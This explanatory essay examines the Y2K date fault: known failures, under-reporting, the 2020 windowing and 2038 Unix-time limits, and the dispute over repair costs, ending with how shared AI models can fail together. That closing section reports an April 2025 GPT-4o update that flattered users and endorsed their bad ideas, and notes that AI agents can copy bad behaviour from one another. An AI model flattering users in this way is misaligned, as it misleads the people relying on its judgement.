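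Absurd errors were much easier to catch. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film, as if it had been rented for 100 years, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera read the year as 1900 and treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, which cost the parents a family subsidy. Indiana made a less obvious error when it issued some new driving licences that expired in 2005 instead of 2004.

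Payment errors could affect many people before anyone stopped them. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not upgraded their card-processing software, although the supplier said it had warned them in February 1999. The software submitted the same charges repeatedly, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. Card companies reported the fault to regulators on 6 January and refused to settle payments for these merchants until the merchants upgraded. Two major card companies told GAO that they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates by 26 January.

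Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received claims dated 1900 or 2099 from hospitals and doctors who had not upgraded their systems. One contractor got about 11,000 of them in two weeks. It corrected the dates until the government told it to stop, because officials didn't want anyone altering claims without the provider's agreement. In a separate failure, a bank could not receive payment files electronically, so contractors sent it diskettes by overnight post for three days, and at least $50 million in payments arrived a day late.

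### Failures caused by the repairs

In the best-known American failure, the Department of Defense lost the ability to process data from some of its spy satellites at midnight GMT. The satellites were still working, but the computers at their ground station had failed. Randle (2000) reported for Voice of America in *Blind Spy* that the cause was a patch meant to prevent Y2K trouble. Engineers had tested the parts of the system separately but never all together.

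Accounts differ on how long the failure lasted. CBS News reported that Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said a backup came into use shortly before midnight Eastern time, nearly five hours after the failure, and could process more than half of the incoming data. Thomas puts the complete loss at two and a half hours and says only a trickle of data came through for several days afterwards. The Chicago Tribune reported that photographic satellites were all but blinded for nearly three days, which the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, denied, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January, Bacon said flatly that the story was wrong.

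Both sides agreed that the normal system was down for much longer than a few hours. It returned on the Sunday night, about two days after it failed. They disagree about how much the backup could do in the meantime, and outsiders can't settle the question because the details are secret. Hamre admitted that some data was lost but said national security was never in danger.

Other repairs caused more ordinary trouble. Manatee County in Florida sent out water and rubbish bills a month late after Y2K fixes filled them with wrong data. The telephone company Ameritech updated its directory software for 2000 and introduced so many errors into Milwaukee's government listings that it agreed to reprint them. At Oak Ridge, a US nuclear weapons site, one part of the system that tracks nuclear material began writing four-digit years while another part still expected two. Staff found the mismatch in a test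 over the rollover weekend and moved the data on magnetic tape instead.

Replacing a system could be riskier than repairing it. Thomas, who was an expert witness in the court case that followed, describes an Australian utility whose hastily introduced replacement system left it unable to issue accurate bills, collect direct debits or monitor its own finances. The utility ran out of money, the state government had to rescue it, and the directors lost their jobs. In Thomas's account, no date fault did comparable damage to any other company. A count of Y2K failures limited to date errors would miss this case, although any account of Y2K's total cost should include it.

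### The claim that 15 reactors shut down

Thomas's list of failures begins with 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The news story Thomas cites is no longer online, and regulators' records do not support the claim.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) states that all 103 operating US plants came through safely. Three reactors had shut down on 30 and 31 December, before the rollover. In an earlier release on the night of the rollover, the Commission attributed one shutdown to a failed transformer and the other two to equipment trouble, and said it did not believe any was related to Y2K. At least seven US reactors had date faults, but only in support systems, and staff fixed most of them by restarting a computer, according to EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly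 Through Y2K*.

In Japan, the potentially most serious fault was at the Fukushima Number 2 plant, where a system that displayed the position of the reactor's control rods failed. Operators read the positions from another computer, according to Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000). Two early stories gave less detail. Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* (2000) mentioned an equipment malfunction at a Japanese nuclear plant that did not put safety at risk. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches* (2000) reported that the Japanese did not consider their plant's fault serious enough to shut it down, and that the two affected plants in Spain quickly fixed theirs.

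The evidence from Ukraine is less certain. The Senate committee listed a system failure that cut a nuclear plant's output by 45 percent, but it had not confirmed that Y2K was the cause. A US Energy Department project that helped prepare Soviet-designed reactors found no major incident at any of them, and INSP's *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors* adds that their critical safety systems were analogue and therefore immune to the date fault.

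The number 15 probably came from a count of glitches. Modern Power Systems reported 16 at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in Britain. Leaving out Britain, which is not in Thomas's list of countries, and adding the Ukrainian case gives 15. This is only a guess, but it would explain how mostly minor faults in monitoring and data transfer came to be reported as shutdowns.

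The International Atomic Energy Agency's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) reports that no incident had implications for safety. This is weaker evidence about shutdowns than it looks, because a reactor can shut down safely. The American records are more useful because they cover shutdowns directly.

### Small errors and missing reports

The Senate committee's final list had more than 250 incidents from some 75 countries, according to Deseret News' *Leap day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide* (2000). Some errors in the list overstate the number of failures, and others understate it.

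Some entries may not be Y2K failures. The committee took them from sources it considered reliable, including news services, but could not confirm each incident or its cause. For example, it included a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, without saying why it might be related to dates. Some incidents also appear twice. South Korea has two entries, one under "Republic of Korea", and both mention an apartment building that lost its heating.

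Missing incidents are a much bigger problem. The committee cited surveys in which about 5 percent of private firms in Britain had computer failures. Among just 100,000 firms, that would be 5,000 failures, or 20 times the number of entries on the worldwide list. Yet Britain was one of the 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, and the committee listed nine entries for Britain.

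Part of this gap arose because the center's reporting system concentrated on problems that reduced a sector's capacity, so a country that printed "1900" on birth certificates could honestly report that everything was normal. Firms also had nothing to gain by announcing an error they had already fixed. Koskinen said on 3 January that some companies were probably having glitches and not telling the government. The International Y2K Cooperation Center likewise thought that many more glitches had occurred than became public.

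The satellite failure shows how much disclosure depended on policy. Hamre said the Pentagon had never before publicly acknowledged a breakdown in its spy satellite system, and did so this time because the Clinton administration had promised to report Y2K problems. Even then, officials at first said there were no problems. A similar failure in a country without such a promise would probably have stayed secret.

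This makes it risky to compare countries by the number of incidents listed. The committee listed about two dozen entries for Japan, including minor ones involving a bicycle park and a university's bone density scanner, but only three for Germany. It seems more likely that Japanese organisations reported more of their failures than that they had more. For the same reason, the list is a poor test of Gartner's country ratings.

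The true number of incidents is roughly the recorded number divided by the chance that an incident gets recorded. If 200 minor billing errors were recorded and each had a 1 percent chance of being recorded, about 20,000 occurred. If the chance was 0.1 percent, about 200,000 did. Nobody knows the chance, so any estimate of small errors could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For a regional blackout, the chance is close to 100 percent because millions of people would notice, so if none were recorded, there were almost certainly none.

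Serious harm was not always visible, however. The hospitals using PathLAN did not know about the fault. A failure that harms a few people in each of many places can escape everyone's attention, even when reporting is honest. The official record also closed early. The American reporting system stopped taking regular reports on 7 January, and the Senate committee's final list, published on 29 February, does not include PathLAN.

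So the record is good evidence that Y2K caused no long national failure of power, telephones or banking. It is also good evidence of many small failures, since hundreds became known even though the owners of the affected systems had little reason to report them. It isn't enough to estimate how many there were, or to conclude that all the harmful ones came to light.

### Windowed repairs that ran out in 2020

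Windowing, which infers the century of a two-digit year from a cut-off year, only postponed the date fault. In Thomas's example, a program with a 1920 cut-off reads 1 January 2020 as 1 January 1920. A 1950 cut-off delays the same fault until 2050. The Senate committee warned of this in 2000, and Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would fail when their windows ended.

The failures of January 2020 were few and scattered, and their causes are hard to establish. New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards on 1 January because the payment software had an end date that nobody had extended. The effect was the same as when the date window in a Y2K repair runs out, but this may have been a deliberate expiry date instead. Splunk, whose software collects and searches computer logs, warned customers in late 2019 that unpatched versions would not recognise two-digit years from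 2020 onwards. The company was founded in 2003, so its programmers had written a new cut-off less than 20 years ahead, not inherited a rushed repair from the 1990s.

As in 1999, programs that processed future dates would have met the problem early. One that checked three-year cards against a 2020 cut-off would have begun to fail in 2017, giving owners some warning and spreading the failures out. Programmers had also chosen different cut-offs. These differences in timing make a single wave of failures less likely than at the rollover, but they also make it harder to tell people which date to prepare for.

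### The 2038 limit

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, known as Unix time. Older systems keep this number in 32 bits, one of which records its sign. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 GMT on 19 January 2038. One second later it will wrap round to a large negative number, which represents a date in December 1901.

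The Senate committee did not expect pervasive problems in 2038. It argued that Y2K came from a widely used programming practice, whereas 2038 and similar date problems came from the limits of particular software. It also argued that publicity about Y2K would make programmers more careful. The first argument is weak, because 32-bit Unix time was also very widely used and spread into phones, routers and industrial equipment after 2000. The second has proved more accurate, at least among people who maintain operating systems.

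Their repair is to store the count in 64 bits, which lasts for about 292 billion years. Most modern computers already do this. For older 32-bit machines, Linux developers finished the main changes to the operating system's core in 2020. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, followed in August 2025 with a release that uses 64-bit time on every type of machine it supports except the old 32-bit PC. Debian kept 32-bit time there so that existing programs would still run, much as firms in the 1980s kept two-digit years to exchange data with older software.

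Updating the operating system does not repair a file format or a program that still stores the time in 32 bits, and many embedded devices never receive updates. Their owners face the same inventory problem as in the 1990s, and at the end of 2026 they have just over 11 years left before the 2038 rollover. A program that calculates the end of a 25-year mortgage has had to handle dates in 2038 since 2013.

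Some devices could fail much sooner. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that fuel-tank gauges made by Dover Fueling Solutions could not handle Unix times beyond a certain point. An attacker who changed the clock could cause login errors and put the gauge out of service. Y2K forecasters could assume that a fault would not occur before its trigger date, but that assumption fails for any device whose clock an outsider can set.

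## Countries and firms that did little, and the dispute over the repair work

The rollover went about as smoothly in countries that had started late as in the United States and Britain, which puzzled many people who had run repair programmes. In *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* (2000), Maggie Parent of the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter said the question was "plaguing all of us", including those who would not admit it.

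The late starters matter because a quiet rollover in a well-prepared country is poor evidence about whether the country needed to prepare. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the date fault was dangerous. If it was dangerous, a country with thorough repairs had a 90 percent chance of a quiet rollover, and a country with no repairs had a 20 percent chance. If it was harmless, every country was certain to have a quiet rollover. With these invented numbers, a quiet rollover in the prepared country should lower the estimate that the fault was dangerous from 50 percent to only 47 percent, while one in the unprepared country should lower it to 17 percent.

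Quiggin made the sceptical case in most detail. Together with the examples other sceptics used, it goes like this:

1. Italy, Russia, South Korea and many small firms did little about the date fault.
2. They used much the same technology as those who did a lot.
3. They had no serious failures.
4. Most of the spending elsewhere was therefore unnecessary, and fix on failure would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

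### How little Italy and Russia did

Italy was the sceptics' best example. According to Quiggin, Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November 1999 the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Quiggin writes that Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely.

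Others replied that much of the work had been out of sight. In late January 2000, Y2K managers from governments, companies and international bodies met in Livermore, California, to discuss what had happened. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports that Italy's coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months after his appointment in late 1998. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities, and nobody had told the government. Motorola, for example, paid for overtime support for paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year.

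Russia and Ukraine also had help. In spring 1999 engineers learned that date faults in the monitoring systems of both countries' nuclear reactors would force the reactors to shut down. American and European organisations worked with local engineers to repair essential equipment. The automatic controls of fossil-fuel power stations had date faults too, so staff ran those stations by hand.

These replies show that Italy and Russia did more than their governments' announcements suggested. But they don't justify the larger programmes elsewhere, because Quiggin had already described Italy's repairs as confined to critical systems, which is roughly what the sceptics wanted everyone to do.

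The two sides also disagree about why several Western governments quietly dropped some of their plans to evacuate diplomatic staff from Eastern Europe. Quiggin took this as a sign that officials no longer believed in the threat, since the Eastern European countries had done little extra work in the meantime. Umpleby's explanation is that American embassies had asked multinational companies about local power and water, and the companies, which would suffer from any failure themselves, said the utilities were in good shape. This seems the better explanation of the American decisions, though it doesn't show how much repair work the utilities had needed.

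South Korea is a weaker example. The Conversation, which rejects the sceptical argument, lists it among the countries that people thought had "got away with doing little", but gives no figures for what the country did.

### Whether they relied on the same technology

John Koskinen of the President's Council said in a January 2000 interview that many power and telephone systems abroad had turned out to be analogue, with gauges instead of digital readouts. The Office of International Information Programs published the interview as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). John Hamre of the Pentagon admitted that its analysts may have assumed the rest of the world ran its businesses the American way. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also concluded that outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone systems.

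Quiggin accepted this explanation for very poor countries but called it "absurd" for Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that among countries with many computers, the least advanced should have suffered most, because they relied most on old mainframes and code from the 1970s and 1980s.

He was right about Italy. The point about old code is only half right, because "less advanced" can mean either running older software or relying less on computers. A bank that still runs a program from 1975 is more exposed to the date fault than one with new software, while a power station with dials and levers is hardly exposed. The risk was probably highest in places that had computerised early and replaced little, which describes many large American and British organisations better than Ukrainian power stations. Low dependence on computers therefore explains much of why Eastern Europe had few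 failures, but little of why Italy did.

### How the late starters got through the night

Nobody seriously disputes that these countries avoided national breakdowns. They had smaller failures, such as the Italian court computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century. Defenders of the repair work argue that failures were also unusually easy to absorb on the night of the rollover. Umpleby cites one report from the Livermore meeting that electricity consumption was only a third of normal, since many organisations had shut their equipment down. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had plenty of capacity to replace it.

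Many organisations had also avoided the date by setting their clocks back, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem described as the most common fix abroad. Setting a clock back 28 years, to 1972, can work well for a machine that only needs the right day of the week, because 1972 has the same weekdays and leap day as 2000. It works badly for a bank, which has to send correct dates to other banks.

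A sceptic can answer that setting a clock back costs almost nothing, so if it kept the power on in one country, engineers elsewhere should have considered it before replacing equipment. This is a good point for isolated machinery, but setting the clock back only postponed some of the expense, because the owners still had to repair the equipment permanently or replace it later.

### Small firms and fix on failure

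Surveys had found many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States unprepared, but few reported trouble afterwards. The President's Council suggested that firms had fixed their problems quickly and told nobody. Quiggin pointed out that this explanation implies fix on failure had worked, and argued that the same approach would have suited the vast majority of systems in large companies and government agencies.

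The official forecasters Brown and Campbell wrote in November 1999 that "fix on failure", repairing systems only after they failed, was the cheapest strategy for some firms, because most of the cost lay in finding faults and testing repairs. They cited a survey in which about 10 percent of businesses were using this strategy for equipment with embedded chips.

Waiting to repair systems until they fail can be much cheaper than checking them all in advance. For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 systems, and checking them costs $2,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Three have date faults, and each would cost $10,000 to repair in a hurry, including lost work. Waiting costs $30,000, so the firm saves $170,000. If one of the three faults would stop the whole business and lose it $1 million, checking everything is the better choice. But if the firm knows which ten systems could stop the business,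 it can check those for $20,000 and leave the other 90 alone. Checks and repairs then cost at most about $50,000 in total.

The last of these policies is close to what Quiggin recommended, and it depends on knowing which ten systems to check. A reader commenting on Quiggin in *Y2K*, an article written 25 years after the event, had worked on a Y2K project and remembered how hard it was to know where to look. Staff could check 100 systems and find nothing, then find a fault in the next one that might be trivial or far-reaching.

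Fix on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure. PathLAN, the British pathology system, gave wrong results for months without showing an error. Another commenter, who had written software for pathology laboratories, explained that samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a visible failure harms patients and leaves a backlog.

Small firms had another advantage in January 2000, because most large organisations had already finished their repairs and programmers and suppliers were free to help. If the large organisations had waited too, the small ones would have had to compete with them for specialists. Koskinen conceded that many organisations had improvised their repairs at the end and come through well, but said that banks with millions of lines of code could not have done so. Federal agencies had started a coordinated effort in 1995 and were still working on their systems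 in mid-1999.

Quiggin now accepts part of this. He agreed in a reply to his commenters that Y2K was "a big deal and the remediation effort was a success" for large organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no such systems, but its instructions included checking the microwave ovens. He still thinks it was a mistake to spend vast amounts to remove one possible error from tax calculations, because such calculations go wrong all the time and people mostly correct them afterwards.

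### Repairs that late starters borrowed

Late starters paid much less for the same work, because automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. In 1996, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, people had expected a shortage of programmers to push the cost above $4 a line by 1998.

Countries that began later also had less to check. Koskinen said it took about a year of testing to learn that lifts were not a problem, and late starters could skip them. In mid-1999 the American chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure listing the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explaining how to repair them. Umpleby adds that only six to eight companies made the supervisory systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks. A repair by one of those companies could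 therefore protect customers in many countries, including customers who had never looked for the fault.

Quiggin replied that experts had insisted organisations must check vast numbers of individual devices, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Italy could borrow the results. He added that if borrowing worked so well, perhaps Australia should have done the same.

The experts can explain why they changed their advice, since individual checks were necessary only until engineers had learned where the faults were. Quiggin's question about Australia is harder to answer. A country of its size could have waited without slowing the development of American tools much. But a manager in 1996 who expected the price to rise from $2 a line to $4 had good reason to start at once, and not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools and the early tests. Italy's experience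 is good evidence of what it cost to start late when others had started early, but not of what would have happened if every country had started late.

### What the work cost

The cost estimates are often repeated, but they are rougher than readers might assume. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected several, including those by the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and a Newsweek journalist.

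| Source | Area | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | United States | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| Koskinen | World | $200 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| Thomas | World | $300–500 billion |
| Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Koskinen explained that he reached $200 billion by taking Brown and Campbell's $100 billion and assuming that the United States had spent close to half of the world's total. Any error in their figure therefore carries over to his. He dismissed higher estimates as not corresponding to reality.

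It is also unclear how much of the price of replacement systems to count as Y2K spending. Koskinen said that federal agencies had replaced old systems instead of repairing them in perhaps 20 to 25 percent of cases, and that many companies had bought new systems two or three years early. If a firm buys a $10 million system two years early and could have earned 7 percent interest on the money, it loses about $1.4 million in interest. Counting the full $10 million as Y2K spending overstates the cost about sevenfold.

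The official estimate of Australia's Y2K spending was A$12 billion. Quiggin suspected that this was too high, because the federal government's own programme cost only A$544 million and was more systematic than most. A lower total would slightly weaken the sceptics' complaint, since less money could have been wasted.

### Spending per telephone line

The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered its critics with a "Y2K Spending Index" for 50 countries. It wanted to compare spending with the number of computer systems in each country, but had no reliable count of those, so it used telephone lines instead. The index is IDC's estimate of a country's Y2K spending in 1999 divided by its number of lines. Thomas reproduces three examples:

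| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The United States spent 340 times as much as Venezuela in total but only about five times as much per telephone line. The center concluded that the real differences between countries were much smaller than they appeared. Across all 50 countries, though, spending per line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of 159 to 1. Telephone lines are a poor proxy for computers, and Sweden very likely had more computers per line than Bulgaria. If Sweden had ten times as many per line, it would still have spent about 16 times as much as Bulgaria per computer.

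A more serious weakness is that the index covers only 1999. Italy did most of its work that year, while the United States had been spending heavily since 1997. Dividing Brown and Campbell's $100 billion by the same 172 million lines gives about $580 per line, which is six times Italy's figure rather than twice. This comparison omits any Italian spending before 1999, so it is somewhat unfair to the United States. Even so, the sceptics were probably right that the gap was large.

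The Senate committee noted that, according to some analysts, Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person on Y2K as the United States.

### IDC's estimate of the waste

Within weeks of the rollover, IDC estimated that organisations worldwide had overspent by about $70 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* gives the breakdown:

| Overspending on | United States | World |
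|---|---|---|
| Repairs | $20–30 billion | $40–50 billion |
| Contingency planning | $8.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Extra staff at New Year | $2.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Total | $31–41 billion | $66–76 billion |

John Gantz, who led the work, called the excess a "hype tax" and blamed politicians, the media and consultants. But $70 billion is 22 percent of IDC's worldwide total of $320 billion, so its estimate contradicts the claim that most of the money was wasted. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who served on Y2K technical committees, later told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the spending had been well spent. Both figures are judgements by people close to the industry, and neither comes from a comparison with organisations that spent less.

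### Was the money well spent?

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether it was worth repairing critical systems, and whether the last part of the spending was worth it.

The fault was certainly real. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence had about 1,700 vulnerable critical systems and found that some 600 (35 percent) needed fixing. Quiggin never denied that the repairs had prevented some problems, but he thought those problems were relatively minor.

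Repairing critical systems was very probably worth it as well. The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax authority, spent £30 million on repairs and estimated that dealing with a failure of its main tax collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. If a failure would have cost £300 million, the repairs were worth the money if they reduced its probability by at least 10 percentage points. That is a low threshold for software that calculated and dated tax payments. The estimate comes from the organisation that spent the money and may be too high, but even if a failure would have cost half as much, a reduction of 20 percentage points would have been enough.

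Whether the whole American programme paid for itself depends on how much it reduced the chance of a major loss, which nobody knows. At $100 billion, it would break even if it removed a 5 percent chance of a $2 trillion loss, about a fifth of a year's American output. If the worst realistic outcome was a recession like the one after the 1973 oil shock, with a loss of perhaps $350 billion, the programme had to remove a 29 percent chance of it.

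Even a programme that breaks even overall can waste a lot of money at the end. Organisations tend to repair their most important systems first, so the last repairs usually remove much less risk than the early ones. The split below is invented:

| Part of the spending | Chance of a $2 trillion loss that it removes | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| First $70 billion | 4.9 percentage points | $98 billion |
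| Last $30 billion | 0.1 percentage points | $2 billion |

The first $70 billion is an excellent investment in this case, but $28 billion of the last $30 billion is wasted. A defender can therefore be right that the spending as a whole is worthwhile, even if a sceptic is right that some of it, such as the work on microwave ovens, is not.

This helps reconcile the best-known verdicts. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the effort justified because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less was too dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to start, but a poor one of the work that organisations continued in late 1999, after tests had shown that embedded chips would rarely fail. Thomas called Y2K a near miss, but accepted that people had exaggerated the threat, partly to sell products and partly to get others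 to act. Quiggin concluded that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected".

Thomas and the committee are convincing about banks, tax offices and other places where dates were central to the work, as is Quiggin about offices with nothing critical to protect. But the evidence doesn't support his word "most", because nobody knows how much of the money went to each kind of workplace.

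### Blame, lawsuits and the price of doubt

Quiggin thought consultants had taken advantage of an existing worry rather than invented the scare. He thought the deeper problem was that individuals had much more to lose from doing too little than from doing too much.

If a firm can spend $10 million to remove a 1 percent chance of a $200 million failure, the expected saving is only $2 million, so it should keep its money. But its manager will be blamed if he refuses to spend the money and the failure happens, whereas the programme will look like a success if he spends it and nothing happens. Koskinen described the same pressure when he said that, after a major failure in January 2000, no company could have defended itself with "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

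People who openly doubted the spending took a personal risk, and any savings went to others. An anonymous manager told Computerworld that he had warned senior colleagues 18 months earlier that they were overspending. They reprimanded him, and he "meekly went back" to writing contingency plans. The cost was also easy to absorb. Umpleby reports that repairs usually came to less than 1 percent of an organisation's operating revenue, and that managers could spend the money first and adjust their budgets later.

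Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000 and was on the other side of the dispute, provides further support. He compared the spending to fire insurance, but wrote in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that he knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more. If organisations had been weighing costs against risks, some should have cut back during 1999 as the news improved.

Quiggin thought lawsuits made the bias worse, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk. He used this to explain why English-speaking countries had reacted most strongly. The spending figures fit this explanation poorly, because Sweden had the highest spending per telephone line of the 50 countries, and Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States. None of these three countries is English-speaking or has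 a tradition of lawsuits like the American one. Heavy dependence on computers explains their spending better, although fear of lawsuits may well have added to the American total.

After the rollover, the bias shifted towards dismissing the danger, because successful prevention looks like waste. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers in which 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. He also checked 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 referred to either an unfounded scare or a temporary boom in equipment sales. A commenter on his later article complained that when nothing happens, the media call preparation a waste of money and call people who didn't prepare lucky but stupid, and Quiggin agreed. High spending before the rollover and public scorn afterwards are therefore both weak evidence of how great the danger was.

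### The evaluation that nobody made

Better data would have settled much of the dispute over the repairs. The simplest test was to keep the old version of a repaired program, run it on a spare machine with the clock set to 2000, and record whether it stopped, gave wrong results or merely printed a wrong date. If a few hundred organisations had done this for a random sample of their systems, researchers could have estimated how much harm the repairs had prevented inside each organisation. The test would have missed failures that spread between organisations.

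Small firms offered a natural comparison, since many had made repairs and many had not. Suppose researchers had interviewed 1,000 of each in early 2000 and found serious failures at 5 percent of the firms that had made repairs and 10 percent of those that had not. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. At $500 an interview, the study would have cost $1 million, or a thousandth of one percent of what the United States spent on Y2K. The researchers would have had to match firms of similar size with similar software, because those that did nothing probably had simpler systems.

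Nobody published a study like this. According to Quiggin, Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was a 17-page report that did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. The British government concluded that the money had been well spent, but relied heavily on reviews by the departments that had spent it. Nearly ten years later, Slate reported that no government, private or academic body had looked into the question since the Senate committee closed.

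One reason is that few people wanted to know. Managers who had spent the money had nothing to gain from an audit, and firms that had fixed a failure quietly had no reason to report it. The coordinating bodies, which had the contacts to collect the data, closed within months. Quiggin added that when everyone has supported a policy, nobody is left to demand an inquiry.

Some people also thought a general assessment was impossible. A reader of Quiggin's 2006 Crooked Timber blog post, *The misallocation of scepticism*, argued that every owner of old software had to audit their own code, because there was no single program that experts could examine for everyone. This is a good reason for each bank to check its own systems, but researchers could still have studied a sample, as they routinely do with things that vary from case to case.

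For future cases, Quiggin suggested evaluating prevention programmes afterwards and paying somebody to argue against the consensus beforehand. He modelled this role on the Catholic Church's "Devil's Advocate", an official who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. He doubted that such measures would have stopped the overspending on Y2K, but thought the role could make a difference. Pope John Paul II abolished the Church's post in 1983, and by 2004 he had created more saints than all the popes since the 16th century combined.

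## How AI could make many systems fail together

The date fault was in so many systems because programmers everywhere had followed the same convention. AI gives systems other things in common. Thousands of organisations use the same few models, and the company behind a model can change it for all its users at once. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor, can copy bad behaviour from one another. AI can also find flaws in ordinary software that much of the world runs, and everyone who runs it then has to make the same urgent repair in the same week.

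### One model behind many decisions

Suppose five employers screen job applications with five unrelated programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of good candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good candidate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, with the same 10 percent error rate, and it judges the candidate the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. An employer that audited only its own screening would find a 10 percent error rate in both cases, so it could not tell from the audit that the errors were shared.

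Sharing a model also weakens backups. Buying the same model through two suppliers protects a firm if one supplier's computers break down, but not if the model gives a wrong answer.

AI companies mostly run their models on their own servers, so customers get an update without installing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Running the model on its own servers had spread the fault to everyone, but it also let OpenAI remove the fault quickly. Software on customers' own machines can be much harder to repair. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines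 by hand.

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. If 1 percent of a million business customers get the update on the first day, and the fault is obvious that day, only 10,000 are affected. But if the full release takes two weeks and the fault takes a month to notice, all million are affected. Releasing in stages therefore gives less protection against wrong answers that look normal, like those from the PathLAN pathology software.

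### Why a vote among models can fail

An organisation that doesn't trust a single model can ask three and take the majority answer. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the same as one model alone.

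Real models fall somewhere in between. The middle rows below assume that the three models are either all correct or all wrong on some share of questions and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.75 | 8.2% | 7.5% |
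| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Unanimous mistakes (the right-hand column) probably matter more in practice, because a careful user will check an answer when the models disagree. A correlation of 0.25 less than doubles the number of wrong majorities but makes unanimous mistakes about 26 times as common.

Voting among models should work better on questions with several possible wrong answers, because two models that err independently will often choose different ones. This advantage disappears if they tend to choose the same wrong answer.

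### How many mistakes models share

The benchmark study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, any two would have agreed a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95 percent of the time.

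At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's view that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 random guessers would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7 percent of four-option questions. The study is more convincing when it recommends using a better model, or grounding the model's answers in reliable sources, instead of relying on consensus.

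Models can share mistakes even when they have no known connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two sets of benchmark results and on a task involving résumés. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. The paper identified no publicly stated relationship between the two. Shared characteristics and accuracy explained only 34 to 62 percent of the variation in how much pairs of models agreed on errors, so a buyer can't rely on choosing models from different companies to avoid shared errors.

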